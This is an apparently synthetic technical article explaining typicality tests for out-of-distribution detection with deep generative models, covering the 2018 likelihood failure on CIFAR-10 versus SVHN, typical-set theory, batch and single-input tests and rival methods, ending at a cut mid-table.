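# Typicality tests for out-of-distribution detection with deep generative models

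## Likelihood, entropy and the typical set

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether a new input comes from a different distribution than a model's training data. A typicality test is one statistical method for doing this with a generative model, which learns the probability distribution behind its training data and can compute how likely a new input is under it. The test compares the input's log-likelihood (the logarithm of that probability or density) with the average for the training data, and flags the input if they differ too much in either direction. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed the test for deep generative models in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), after finding that a simpler and much older method fails badly on images.

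Neural networks need out-of-distribution detection because they often fail without warning. A classifier may confidently put a rotated handwritten digit in the wrong class, when a detector could have rejected the image first or passed it to a human. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, define the task as assigning an observation to one of two distributions when training data is available from only one of them. Developers are usually in this position, which makes detection difficult. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, describe a harder version, common when a company serves predictions to anonymous users over the internet, in which each user may send a single input from their own distribution.

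Most of the experiments use one of three families of generative model. A normalizing flow maps each input x through an invertible function to a point z of simple noise, usually a standard Gaussian. Its log-likelihood is exactly log p(z) plus the logarithm of the factor by which the function stretches volume around x. Glow, from 2018, is the usual example. An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN for images, predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and adds up the log-probabilities, which also gives an exact log-likelihood. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the input into a latent code and reconstructs the input from that code. It gives only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. This work doesn't use generative adversarial networks, because their likelihoods are hard even to approximate.

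### Bishop's rule and the error rates

The obvious way to use such a model is to flag inputs to which it assigns low likelihood. The standard reference for this idea is Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Bishop wanted to show that a network would stay reliable in routine industrial use, and tested the method on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection*, describe the rule as a density threshold above which inputs count as normal. The developer can set the threshold so that the accepted region holds, say, 95% of the probability. This likelihood test is one-sided, since it flags only low likelihoods and treats the points of highest density as the most normal.

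Any such threshold can produce two kinds of error. The test can flag an in-distribution input (a type I error) or miss an OOD input (a type II error). The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that the test flags, which is 5% for the 95% threshold if the model is accurate. The detection rate, or power, is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. A developer can set the false-alarm rate with in-distribution data alone, but cannot determine the detection rate that way because it depends on what the OOD inputs turn out to be.

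Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, describe the usual summary of that trade: the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate across all thresholds. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random in-distribution input. For the one-sided test, as Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, write it,

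AUROC = Pr( log p(x) > log p(x′) ),

where x is an in-distribution input and x′ an OOD one. A value of 0.5 is chance. A value well below 0.5 is worse than useless as it stands, since it means the detector systematically prefers the wrong inputs. AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would deploy, so a respectable figure can hide a poor detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### The 2018 result

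Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested Bishop's rule in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and scored images from SVHN (house numbers cropped from Google Street View). They trained another on FashionMNIST (grayscale pictures of clothing) and scored the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension (bits divided by the number of pixel values in the image), where a lower value means a higher likelihood.

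| Glow trained on | Its own test images | OOD images | Constant image | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |

Random pixels get very low likelihoods, so the one-sided test does detect some OOD inputs. But both models assigned higher likelihoods to the OOD images than to test images from their own training distribution, and a higher likelihood still to a blank image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between OOD and test images amounts to roughly 3,300 bits (2,290 nats) for the average image. The histograms show the whole SVHN set shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers do not explain the gap.

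PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same effect as Glow on both pairs, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed the result. Choi and colleagues independently reported the CIFAR-10 result at about the same time. The failure does not occur when the datasets in each pair are swapped. Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihood than SVHN images, as Bishop's rule predicts, and Glow trained on MNIST likewise gives FashionMNIST images lower likelihood than MNIST images.

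The problem has persisted through eight years of better models. Bomatter and colleagues trained a continuous normalizing flow, a modern type of flow that maps data to noise through a learned differential equation. The one-sided test had an AUROC of 0.105 with CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN as the OOD set, and 0.980 with the two datasets swapped. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 0.064 for Glow in the first setup, which means that Glow assigns the SVHN image a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 image in about 94 of every 100 random pairs.

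Flagging inputs with low likelihood works much better outside images. Kim and colleagues ran this one-sided test with a normalizing flow on 47 tabular datasets, and its average AUROC of 0.86 was the highest among the 14 methods they compared. They count a failure only when most rival detectors clearly outperform the test on the same data, so an occasional dataset with an AUROC below 0.5 does not count as one. Even so, severe inversions were rare. They attribute the difference from images to weaker correlations between features and to lower dimension, as most of these tables have fewer than 100 columns.

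Why would a model prefer data it has never seen? Nalisnick and colleagues' 2018 paper offers a partial answer for a simplified Glow, in which the volume factor is the same for every input. Suppose that the training distribution P and the OOD distribution Q have the same mean x₀. Expanding the log-likelihood to second order around that mean gives

E_Q[log p(x)] − E_P[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[ ∇² log p(x₀) · (Σ_Q − Σ_P) ],

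where Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariances of the two datasets. In this model the log-density curves downwards, so the relevant second derivatives are negative. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in all three colour channels, which makes the whole expression positive whatever values the model's parameters take. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The approximation is crude, as the paper concedes, but it made a prediction that the researchers could check: fading images towards mid-grey, which shrinks their variance, should raise their likelihood. It did, for both datasets.

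When researchers draw new images from the CIFAR-10 model, house numbers never appear, even though the model gives images of house numbers a higher density than its own training data.

### Entropy and the typical set

The two facts are compatible because a density is not a probability. The probability of a region is the integral of the density over it, so a region of modest density and enormous volume can hold more probability than a tiny region around the density's peak. In information theory, the standard description of where the probability lies is the typical set.

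It starts from the entropy of a distribution p, the average negative log-likelihood of inputs drawn from p and measured under p itself:

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx.

The (ε, N)-typical set contains the sequences of N inputs whose average negative log-likelihood lies within a margin ε of the entropy. For independent draws x₁, …, x_N the condition is

H − ε ≤ −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) ≤ H + ε.

By the asymptotic equipartition property, the average in the middle converges to H as N grows, so for any ε and a large enough N, a sequence drawn from p lands in the typical set with probability greater than 1 − ε. For independent draws, this convergence is the law of large numbers applied to the log-likelihood.

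Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The single most likely sequence is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times more likely than any particular sequence with ten tails. But there are about 17 trillion sequences with ten tails, and together they account for about 13% of all runs, whereas all heads occurs about once in 38,000 runs. The average negative log-likelihood per toss is 0.105 nats for the all-heads sequence, compared with an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the most likely sequence is not typical when ε is small.

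The property depends on averaging over many terms. A long sequence of independent draws supplies them, but a single image seems not to, since N is then 1. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) point out in a footnote that if the likelihood is a product over the input's dimensions, its logarithm is a sum over them, so the same averaging happens within one input. This argument requires many roughly independent dimensions. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so the guarantee for single images is considerably weaker than 3,072 dimensions would suggest.

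### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

The standard Gaussian meets the requirement perfectly, which makes it the usual illustration. Take d = 3,072 independent dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The negative log-likelihood of a point x is ½‖x‖² + (d/2) log 2π, and the entropy is d/2 + (d/2) log 2π. Subtracting one from the other leaves

−log p(x) − H = ½ (‖x‖² − d).

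A point's negative log-likelihood therefore equals the entropy if and only if its distance from the origin is √d, here about 55.4. The squared norm of a random draw has mean d and variance 2d, so the difference above has a standard deviation of √(d/2), or about 39 nats. Nearly all draws fall in a thin shell, or annulus, around that radius, because their distance from the origin has a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

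The origin is the mode, the point of highest density, and its negative log-likelihood is d/2 = 1,536 nats below the entropy. Its density is therefore about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of a typical draw, and its negative log-likelihood is about 39 standard deviations below the mean. The chance that a draw lands even within half the typical radius is less than one in 10⁴²⁴, because a ball of that size has only 1/2³⁰⁷² of the volume of a ball with the typical radius.

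The discrepancy grows with dimension. The negative log-likelihood at the origin is one standard deviation from the entropy in two dimensions, which is unremarkable, but about seven in 100 dimensions. This fits the finding that Bishop's rule does better on tables than on images, although a Gaussian with independent coordinates is a very idealised model of either.

In this example, a density threshold that accepts 95% of the Gaussian's draws has the intended false-alarm rate of 5%. The flaw in this one-sided test is that it also accepts the entire interior of the shell, where draws almost never fall. This would hardly matter if OOD inputs were spread evenly through space, because the interior has so little volume. Real OOD data are structured, however, and a set of smooth, low-contrast images can lie in a region like this, with high density but negligible probability.

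Nalisnick and colleagues concluded in 2019 that a detector should check how close an input's negative log-likelihood is to the entropy, rather than how high its density is. Researchers still dispute whether typicality correctly explains the 2018 result, but the resulting score remains in use. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a benchmark on recordings of brain activity, includes both the log-likelihood, where low values suggest an out-of-distribution input, and the absolute difference |−log p(x) − H|, where H is estimated from in-distribution validation data. For the Gaussian above, the origin has the highest possible log-likelihood, but its negative log-likelihood differs from the entropy by 1,536 nats, compared with a few dozen for a typical draw.

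## Building and running the test on a batch of inputs

The typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 gives a single verdict on a batch of M inputs. M can be 1, but their main results are for batches of 2, 10 and 25, because the typical set is defined in terms of an average over many draws. This is a goodness-of-fit test whose null hypothesis is that the batch comes from the model's learned distribution, and the developer does not have to specify the alternative.

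Most older goodness-of-fit tests need either the model's cumulative distribution function, which nobody can compute for a deep generative model, or an empirical distribution of the data, which loses statistical strength exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. The typicality test avoids both problems by first reducing each input to a single number, its log-likelihood.

### The procedure

1. Train a generative model, keeping a validation set out of the training.
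2. Estimate the entropy as the average negative log-likelihood of the N training inputs: Ĥ = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₙ).
3. Pick a batch size M. Draw K batches of M inputs from the validation set, with replacement, and compute for each batch the gap ε̂ = | −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − Ĥ |.
4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those K gaps.
5. Compute the same gap for each new batch, and flag the batch as OOD if the gap exceeds the threshold.

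The first four steps happen before deployment. After that, almost all the computation is in running the model on the M new inputs, because the only other work is taking an average and making a comparison.

The entropy of a deep model has no closed form, so step 2 requires an estimate. The obvious method is to draw many samples from the model and average their negative log-likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this and found that it detected OOD data markedly worse than averaging over the training data. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the sample-based version never flagged a batch of NotMNIST (letters in many typefaces) at M = 10 or M = 25, while the training-data version flagged 69% and 100%. With Glow trained on ImageNet, the sample-based version flagged 29% of SVHN pairs and the training-data version flagged 78%. The sample-based version did better in only one setting, FashionMNIST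 against MNIST at M = 2. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's samples, whose likelihoods are more spread out than those of real images, and they expect better models to narrow it.

The training-data version of the test averages −log p(x) over real images, which estimates the cross-entropy rather than the model's entropy. The cross-entropy is the entropy of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty for the model's misfit, and it equals the model's entropy only if the model is perfect. With a real model, the test checks whether a new batch has the same mean log-likelihood as the training data. This loosens the connection to the theory of typical sets, but it is arguably what a developer wants, since the system should accept real in-distribution images whether or not the model can generate convincing ones.

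The threshold comes from a bootstrap, which resamples real data to measure how much a statistic varies by chance. The bootstrap uses held-out data because a model may overfit and give its training images higher likelihoods than new images from the same source. In the experiments, the researchers used 5,000 images from the test split for the bootstrap and another 5,000, divided into batches, for the evaluation. They repeated the whole process ten times with new random splits. They used K = 50 bootstrap resamples and saw no marked change with more. Choosing the 95th or 99th percentile made little difference to detection, and they chose the 99th because it gave slightly fewer false alarms.

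Fifty bootstrap batches is a small sample for estimating a 99th percentile. The estimate falls at or near the largest of the 50 gaps, and a new in-distribution batch will exceed that largest gap about once in 51 times (own calculation, assuming independent batches). The real false-alarm rate should therefore be about 2% or higher rather than the nominal 1%, and the measured rates of 0% to 5% are consistent with that. A developer who needs a false-alarm rate of 1% should use thousands of bootstrap batches, which takes very little extra compute because the validation log-likelihoods need computing only once.

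Each batch size M needs its own threshold, because averages over larger batches vary less. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the negative log-likelihood of a single draw has a standard deviation of about 39 nats. The threshold that gives 1% false alarms is then about 71 nats from the entropy for M = 2, 32 nats for M = 10 and 20 nats for M = 25. Applying the M = 25 threshold to batches of two would wrongly flag about 47% of in-distribution pairs (own calculation).

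### What it detected

Nalisnick and colleagues tested the three model families from the 2018 experiments. The table gives the share of OOD batches that the typicality test flagged.

| Model and training data | OOD batches | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
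| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, SVHN | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

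The typicality test comes close to solving a case that made the one-sided likelihood test look hopeless, in which Glow is trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. It flagged 42% of SVHN batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, with false alarms on 1% of CIFAR-10 batches in both cases. Glow assigns SVHN's house numbers higher likelihoods than its training data, and a two-sided test can detect this because it also flags batches whose likelihood is too high.

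However, two inputs are usually too few. At M = 2, the detection rate passed 90% in only three of the twelve rows. In two of those, Glow was trained on SVHN and the OOD images were more varied photographs, a setup where the one-sided test already worked.

### The rival tests

The same experiments included other tests, also at the 1% significance level. Four of them compare log-likelihoods or quantities derived from them, and they require very different amounts of computation.

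A two-sample t-test checks whether the mean log-likelihood of the batch differs from that of the training data. It uses no validation data or bootstrap, yet its results were almost the same as the typicality test's. The t-test scored 44% against the typicality test's 42% for SVHN pairs under the CIFAR-10 model, and 67% against 69% for NotMNIST at M = 10 under Glow. So on these datasets most of the power comes from comparing mean log-likelihoods in both directions, and the bootstrap adds little. The bootstrap should matter more when a model has overfitted, because a t-test against the training data would then reject new data from the same distribution once the batch is large enough.

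The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the whole distribution of log-likelihoods, so it can detect a difference in spread or shape even when the mean is unchanged. On the hardest natural-image pair in the table, Glow trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10, it flagged 89% of batches at M = 25, compared with 74% for the typicality test. But it flagged no batches of two in any experiment. The usual large-sample formula may explain this, since its smallest possible p-value for two observations is 2e⁻⁴, or 3.7% (own calculation), which is too large to reject at the 1% level.

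Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and kernelized Stein discrepancy (KSD) retain much more information about each input. Both use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. MMD compares the batch with training data, while KSD compares it with the model directly. Here the kernel compared gradients of the log-likelihood. The researchers took these gradients with respect to the input because the natural choice, gradients with respect to the model's parameters, would have required a vector of more than two million numbers per image for Glow.

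| Test | Work per decision grows as | Glow, MNIST | Glow, NotMNIST | PixelCNN, NotMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | M | 100% | 69% | 1% |
| t-test | M | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| KS | M log M | 100% | 61% | 0% |
| MMD | N × M × d | 63% | 37% | 100% |
| KSD | M² × d | 21% | 1% | 61% |

These are detection rates at M = 10 for models trained on FashionMNIST, with N the number of training inputs and d the number of dimensions. The extra work clearly improves detection only in the last column. MMD also needs at least part of the training set at test time, and KSD needs three gradients of the model. Nalisnick and colleagues judged that both require too much computation for online decisions on natural images and left them out of those experiments. The annulus method, which tests latent codes instead of likelihoods, gave erratic results.

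### Why batches help

A simple model accounts for most of the improvement from M = 2 to M = 10 (own calculation). Suppose that in-distribution log-likelihoods follow a normal distribution, and that OOD log-likelihoods have the same spread but a mean that lies δ standard deviations away. The mean of M independent inputs varies less than a single input by a factor of √M, while the distance between the two means stays the same. Measured against the remaining noise, the shift is therefore √M × δ. A two-sided test with 1% false alarms puts its threshold at 2.58 on that scale, so

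detection rate ≈ Φ(√M × δ − 2.58),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The 42% detection rate for pairs of SVHN images gives δ ≈ 1.7. With that value, the formula predicts a detection rate of about 19% for a single image, nearly 90% for a batch of five, and over 99% for a batch of ten. The measured rate for batches of ten was 100%.

The formula fits less well in other cases. For NotMNIST under Glow, the 8% detection rate at M = 2 implies δ ≈ 0.8 and predicts 52% at M = 10, but the measured rate was 69%. The rate would rise more steeply than predicted if OOD likelihoods were less spread out than in-distribution ones. The VAE missed 4% of MNIST batches even at M = 25, where the formula predicts essentially no misses. The formula is good enough for estimating how large a batch has to be, but a developer should still measure the detection rate at the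 chosen M.

The formula does correctly show that the required batch size grows as 1/δ², where δ is the difference between the mean log-likelihoods. A large enough batch will therefore reveal any nonzero difference, but no batch size helps if the means are equal.

### Where larger batches fail

For a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the likelihood histograms of FashionMNIST and NotMNIST overlap almost completely. The test flagged 1% of NotMNIST batches at every batch size, no more than it would flag by chance. With a VAE trained on the same clothing images, it flagged 99% of NotMNIST batches of two images. Whether a dataset can be detected therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and a developer who follows steps 1 to 5 won't learn from them that a particular model has this problem.

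When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on batches from CIFAR-100, the detection rate was only about 20% even at M = 150. By the formula above, that corresponds to a shift of 0.14 standard deviations, and a 90% detection rate would require batches of roughly 740 images. Nalisnick and colleagues were not surprised by the low rate because they took CIFAR-10 to be a subset of CIFAR-100. The two datasets actually have different classes, but both consist of small photographs from the same larger collection, so a model of pixels is unlikely to tell them apart easily.

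The third failure occurs with Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 peak at nearly the same value as those of the portraits. When the researchers computed the gap over whole datasets, it was smaller for the CIFAR images than for held-out CelebA images, so any threshold that flagged the CIFAR images would also reject genuine portraits. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUROC for CelebA against CIFAR-10 of 0.072 at M = 5 and 0.017 at M = 10.

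Step 2 is probably why more data can make the test worse. Zhang and colleagues could not get the likelihoods of CelebA's training and test portraits to match, and they concede that this may make the comparison unfair to the typicality test. If the mean log-likelihood of held-out portraits differs from the training mean by g, the gap for genuine batches approaches g as M grows, and so does the bootstrap threshold. Any OOD source whose mean is within g of the training mean, on either side, then passes at every batch size. Estimating the entropy from a second held-out set would remove the offset without adding computation, but it cannot separate datasets whose means are the same.

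A later replication offers some support for this. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, estimated the entropy by averaging over held-out data and got an AUROC of 0.91 for CelebA against CIFAR-10 at M = 5. They trained their own Glow models, so the entropy estimate is not the only difference from the original experiment.

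Dauncey and colleagues also ran the test on all 20 ordered pairs of five image datasets, a less selective set than the original pairs. At M = 5 the AUROC was above 0.95 for 11 pairs, including CIFAR-10 against SVHN at 0.996, and below 0.5 for three. In those three, the model had been trained on CIFAR-10 or on small ImageNet pictures, the two most varied datasets, and they question whether such a model should be expected to reject other natural photographs.

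For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA in batches of five images (M = 5), one group reports an AUROC of 0.47, while Zhang and colleagues report 1.00. The two groups used different trained models, and even the algorithm used to shrink the images to 32 × 32 pixels can change results considerably. A published result for a pair of datasets is therefore weak evidence of how another team's model will perform on the same pair.

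Changing an image's contrast can also hide it from the test. Zhang and colleagues doubled the contrast of the SVHN images, which made their likelihoods under the CIFAR-10 model similar to those of CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC dropped from 0.986 to 0.335 at M = 5, and was 0.272 at M = 10. Similar adjustments worked on almost every pair of datasets they tried. The manipulation requires no knowledge of the model's parameters, so the typicality test does not protect against deliberate evasion.

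### What a batch verdict assumes

The calculations so far assume that all M inputs come independently from one source. This is reasonable for a sensor that has drifted or for a shipment of scans from one hospital. Researchers call the batch version of the problem group anomaly detection, and its applications include particle collisions and clusters of galaxies. The assumption is unreasonable for a service that receives single inputs from many anonymous users, where a batch is just the inputs that arrived at about the same time.

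Inputs in a batch can be dependent even when they come from the same source. Suppose a developer sets the threshold with randomly chosen photographs and then applies the test to 25 consecutive video frames. The frames are nearly identical, so their mean score varies about as much as the score of a single image, but the threshold is five times tighter than it would be for a single image. Under the normal model, the test would flag about 61% of ordinary clips (own calculation). The bootstrap batches should have the same structure as the batches tested in use, so in this case they should be clips.

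Batching makes an isolated OOD input harder to detect, because the ordinary inputs around it dilute the shift in the mean. If a share f of the batch is OOD, the mean moves by only f × δ, and the batch has to be 1/f² times as large for the same detection rate. With δ = 1.7, as for SVHN, a detection rate of 90% takes about 5 images if all of them are OOD, 21 if half are, and 515 if a tenth are (own calculation). A batch of one house number and nine ordinary photographs has about a 2% chance of being flagged, compared with 1% for a batch of only ordinary photographs. Tested alone, the house number would have about a 19% chance.

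Dilution is also a problem for other batch tests. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of detecting changes in e-commerce data, reproduces earlier image experiments with KS and MMD tests in which 10%, 50% or 100% of the test data is altered. When only a small fraction of the data was altered, the tests had the most trouble detecting adversarial changes, which are small perturbations computed to mislead a classifier.

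Mixing can also cancel a shift altogether. If half of the inputs are δ standard deviations too likely and the other half are δ too unlikely, their log-likelihoods average out to the entropy even though every input is OOD. If each input instead has an even chance of being either kind, some batches will be uneven enough to flag. For δ = 1.7 this happens about 19% of the time, and the rate does not rise with M, because larger batches approach an even split as fast as the threshold tightens (own calculation).

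In experiments by Zhang and colleagues with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test had an AUROC of 0.986 on SVHN and 1.00 on CelebA at M = 5. When they mixed the two sets in equal parts, the AUROC fell to 0.608, and at M = 10 it was 0.528, hardly better than chance. Mixing did not lower the AUROC when the average negative log-likelihoods of both sources were on the same side of the model's entropy. With a model trained on SVHN, the test still had an AUROC of 1.00 on a mixture of CelebA and CIFAR-10.

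A batch that mixes very likely and very unlikely inputs can have an ordinary mean log-likelihood, but its log-likelihoods are unusually spread out. A developer who suspects such batches can at least check the spread within each batch or run the KS test on its log-likelihoods.

### Using more of the batch than its mean likelihood

Two other methods also use a batch but compute something different from it. The older one relies on batch normalization, a common neural network component that rescales internal values by their mean and variance. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch; afterwards, they come from the whole training set. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, Song, Song and Ermon (2019) switched a trained model back to training mode, so that each test batch supplied its own mean and variance. They used RealNVP, a normalizing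 flow that preceded Glow, trained on CIFAR-10. The switch raised the negative log-likelihood of CIFAR-10 images only from 3.48 to 3.51 bits per dimension, but raised that of SVHN's house-number images from 2.44 to 11.10. The SVHN images therefore went from more likely than the CIFAR-10 images to far less likely.

Song and colleagues used the size of this jump as a score. They evaluate an input twice, once in a batch of mostly training images and once in a batch of mostly test images, and flag it if the two likelihoods differ a lot. The AUROC was 1.00 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.98 against ImageNet. Each input gets its own score, but the score still depends on a batch, because the other test images in the second batch come from the same OOD set as the input. The method also needs a model with batch normalization, which the standard Glow does not have.

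The newer method, which Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan proposed in August 2026 in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaces the single likelihood with many. A probabilistic circuit is a generative model in the form of a graph. Each node at the bottom holds a simple distribution over one variable. Product nodes multiply distributions over separate groups of variables, sum nodes take weighted mixtures, and the top node gives the likelihood of the whole input. Every node in between also computes a valid likelihood for its own subset of the variables, but ordinary likelihood tests use only the one from the top node.

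The new detector collects the likelihoods from the bottom nodes and the sum nodes into a vector, averages the vectors over a batch of M inputs, and measures the Euclidean distance from this average to the mean vector μ predicted by the circuit. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the vector under the circuit, the squared distance for an in-distribution batch has mean tr(Σ)/M and a standard deviation of roughly √(2 tr(Σ²))/M. The threshold on the squared distance is that mean plus z standard deviations, with z = 1.64 for 5% false alarms. For circuits with a suitable structure and discrete variables, μ and Σ can be computed exactly from the circuit, so the method needs neither a bootstrap nor held-out data.

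On five tabular datasets, with one class as training data and another as the OOD source, the new detector flagged 71.6% of OOD batches of 10 inputs. MMD, the next-best method, flagged 68.1%, and the typicality test flagged 35.2%. With batches of 100, the new detector flagged 98.7% and the typicality test 60.8%. On single inputs, the new detector did worse, flagging 4.0% compared with 11.9% for the typicality test. The size of its advantage in small batches is uncertain, because in a separate comparison of node types on the same datasets, the same choice of nodes flagged only 36.9% of batches of 10. In that comparison it flagged 91.8% of batches of 100, still far above the typicality test's 60.8%.

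The vector also shows where a batch differs. When the researchers trained a circuit on digits including 0 and tested it on 8s, the nodes with the largest discrepancies covered the middle of the image, where an 8 has a stroke that a 0 lacks. A mixed batch can still go undetected because this detector, too, compares averages, but only if the high and low values cancel at every selected node.

A test calibrated without held-out data raises more false alarms on real inputs as the batch size grows. On batches that the circuit itself generated, false alarms stayed near the intended 5%. On real in-distribution batches from the tabular datasets, they reached 17.8% at M = 1,000, because no circuit fits its data perfectly and a large batch makes the misfit easier to detect. For full-size MNIST digits, which the circuit modelled poorly, the figure was 82.3%. The typicality test did worse on the tabular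 datasets, with 75.3% false alarms at M = 1,000, but Bhumika K and colleagues had calibrated it on samples from the circuit so that they could compare all the methods on equal terms. The 2019 bootstrap takes its threshold from real held-out inputs, so a misfit widens the margin. This keeps the false-alarm rate close to its target but makes the test less sensitive to OOD batches whose mean falls inside the wider margin.

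## Testing a single input

When M = 1, the gap is | −log p(x) − Ĥ | for the one input, and the developer no longer needs the bootstrap. In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) computed the gap once for every validation input and used the distribution of those gaps directly. With 5,000 validation images, a 1% false-alarm rate puts the threshold at about the 50th largest gap.

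What the test loses is the averaging. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove a bound that makes the loss explicit. If s inputs come from a distribution p with entropy H, and a model q scores them, then

Pr( the average of −log q(x) is more than ε from H ) ≤ ( KL(p, q)² + Var[log q(x)] / s ) / ε².

The first term is the model's misfit, which doesn't depend on s. The second shrinks as the batch grows, but it isn't reduced for a single input. The margin ε then has to be wide enough to allow for the ordinary variation between individual inputs, and the test detects an OOD input only if its log-likelihood falls outside that margin. The result depends on how much the histograms of OOD and in-distribution log-likelihoods overlap.

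For the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the margin is narrow, about 101 nats on either side of the entropy for 1% false alarms. The log-likelihoods of photographs vary far more. Under Glow, the average SVHN image is about 2,290 nats more likely than the average CIFAR-10 image, and judging from the detection results for pairs and single images, this gap is roughly 1.7 to 2.1 standard deviations. The log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images must therefore have a standard deviation of about 1,100 to 1,350 nats, some 30 times the Gaussian's 39 (own calculation, assuming equal spreads and similar Glow models). If their standard deviation were also 39 nats, the gap would be 58 standard deviations, and a single SVHN image would be enough for detection.

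So the thin shell that motivates the test does not describe well where single photographs lie. Almost every pixel is easy to predict in a photograph of an aeroplane against a clear sky and hard to predict in one of a dog in long grass, so summing over pixels does not cancel the difference between them. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) write in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that they know of concentration results only for log-concave distributions and stationary ergodic processes, neither of which describes the general distributions found in many applications.

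### Decisions that cannot wait for a batch

Many systems still have to decide about one input at a time. A classifier of brain recordings may receive a recording from a new patient, or one made with an unfamiliar amplifier or the wrong filter setting, and it can then abstain or refer the case to a neurologist. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* reports that a classifier separating normal from abnormal recordings was right on 80.5% of ordinary test segments. Its accuracy fell to 67.5% when the test set also included a copy of each segment with the wrong sampling rate. A different single-input detector, set for 1% false alarms, rejected about half of the mixed set and brought accuracy on the rest back to 80.7%.

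A batch was arguably available there, since each segment lasts two seconds and a wrong sampling rate affects the whole recording. But a self-driving car can't collect 25 strange scenes before it reacts. Someone cleaning a dataset needs to know which images to remove, and rejecting a whole batch doesn't identify them.

### The cost and gain of a two-sided score

How much does the second threshold help when there is only one input? A simple model gives a usable answer (own calculation). Let X be the negative log-likelihood of a random in-distribution input minus the entropy, and Y the same quantity for a random OOD input. Suppose both are normal with the same spread, and X has mean zero. The one-sided AUROC, a, is the probability that Y − X is positive. The two-sided score ranks the pair correctly when |Y| > |X|, which is the same as

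(Y − X)(Y + X) > 0.

Both factors must have the same sign. Because the spreads are equal, the covariance of the factors, Var(Y) − Var(X), is zero, so they are independent. They also have the same distribution, because X is symmetric around zero. Both are positive with probability a² and both negative with probability (1 − a)², so

two-sided AUROC = a² + (1 − a)².

The formula gives the same value for a and 1 − a because the two-sided score ignores direction. The two-sided score beats the one-sided score exactly when a is below 0.5. When a is between 0.5 and 1, the second threshold lowers the AUROC, with the largest drop at a = 0.75, from 0.75 to 0.625. The gain can be much larger than this loss. At a = 0, where the one-sided ranking is completely inverted, the two-sided score detects perfectly.

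Morningstar and colleagues scored single images both ways with the same Glow models, which allows a check.

| Training data | OOD images | One-sided AUROC | Formula | Measured two-sided AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
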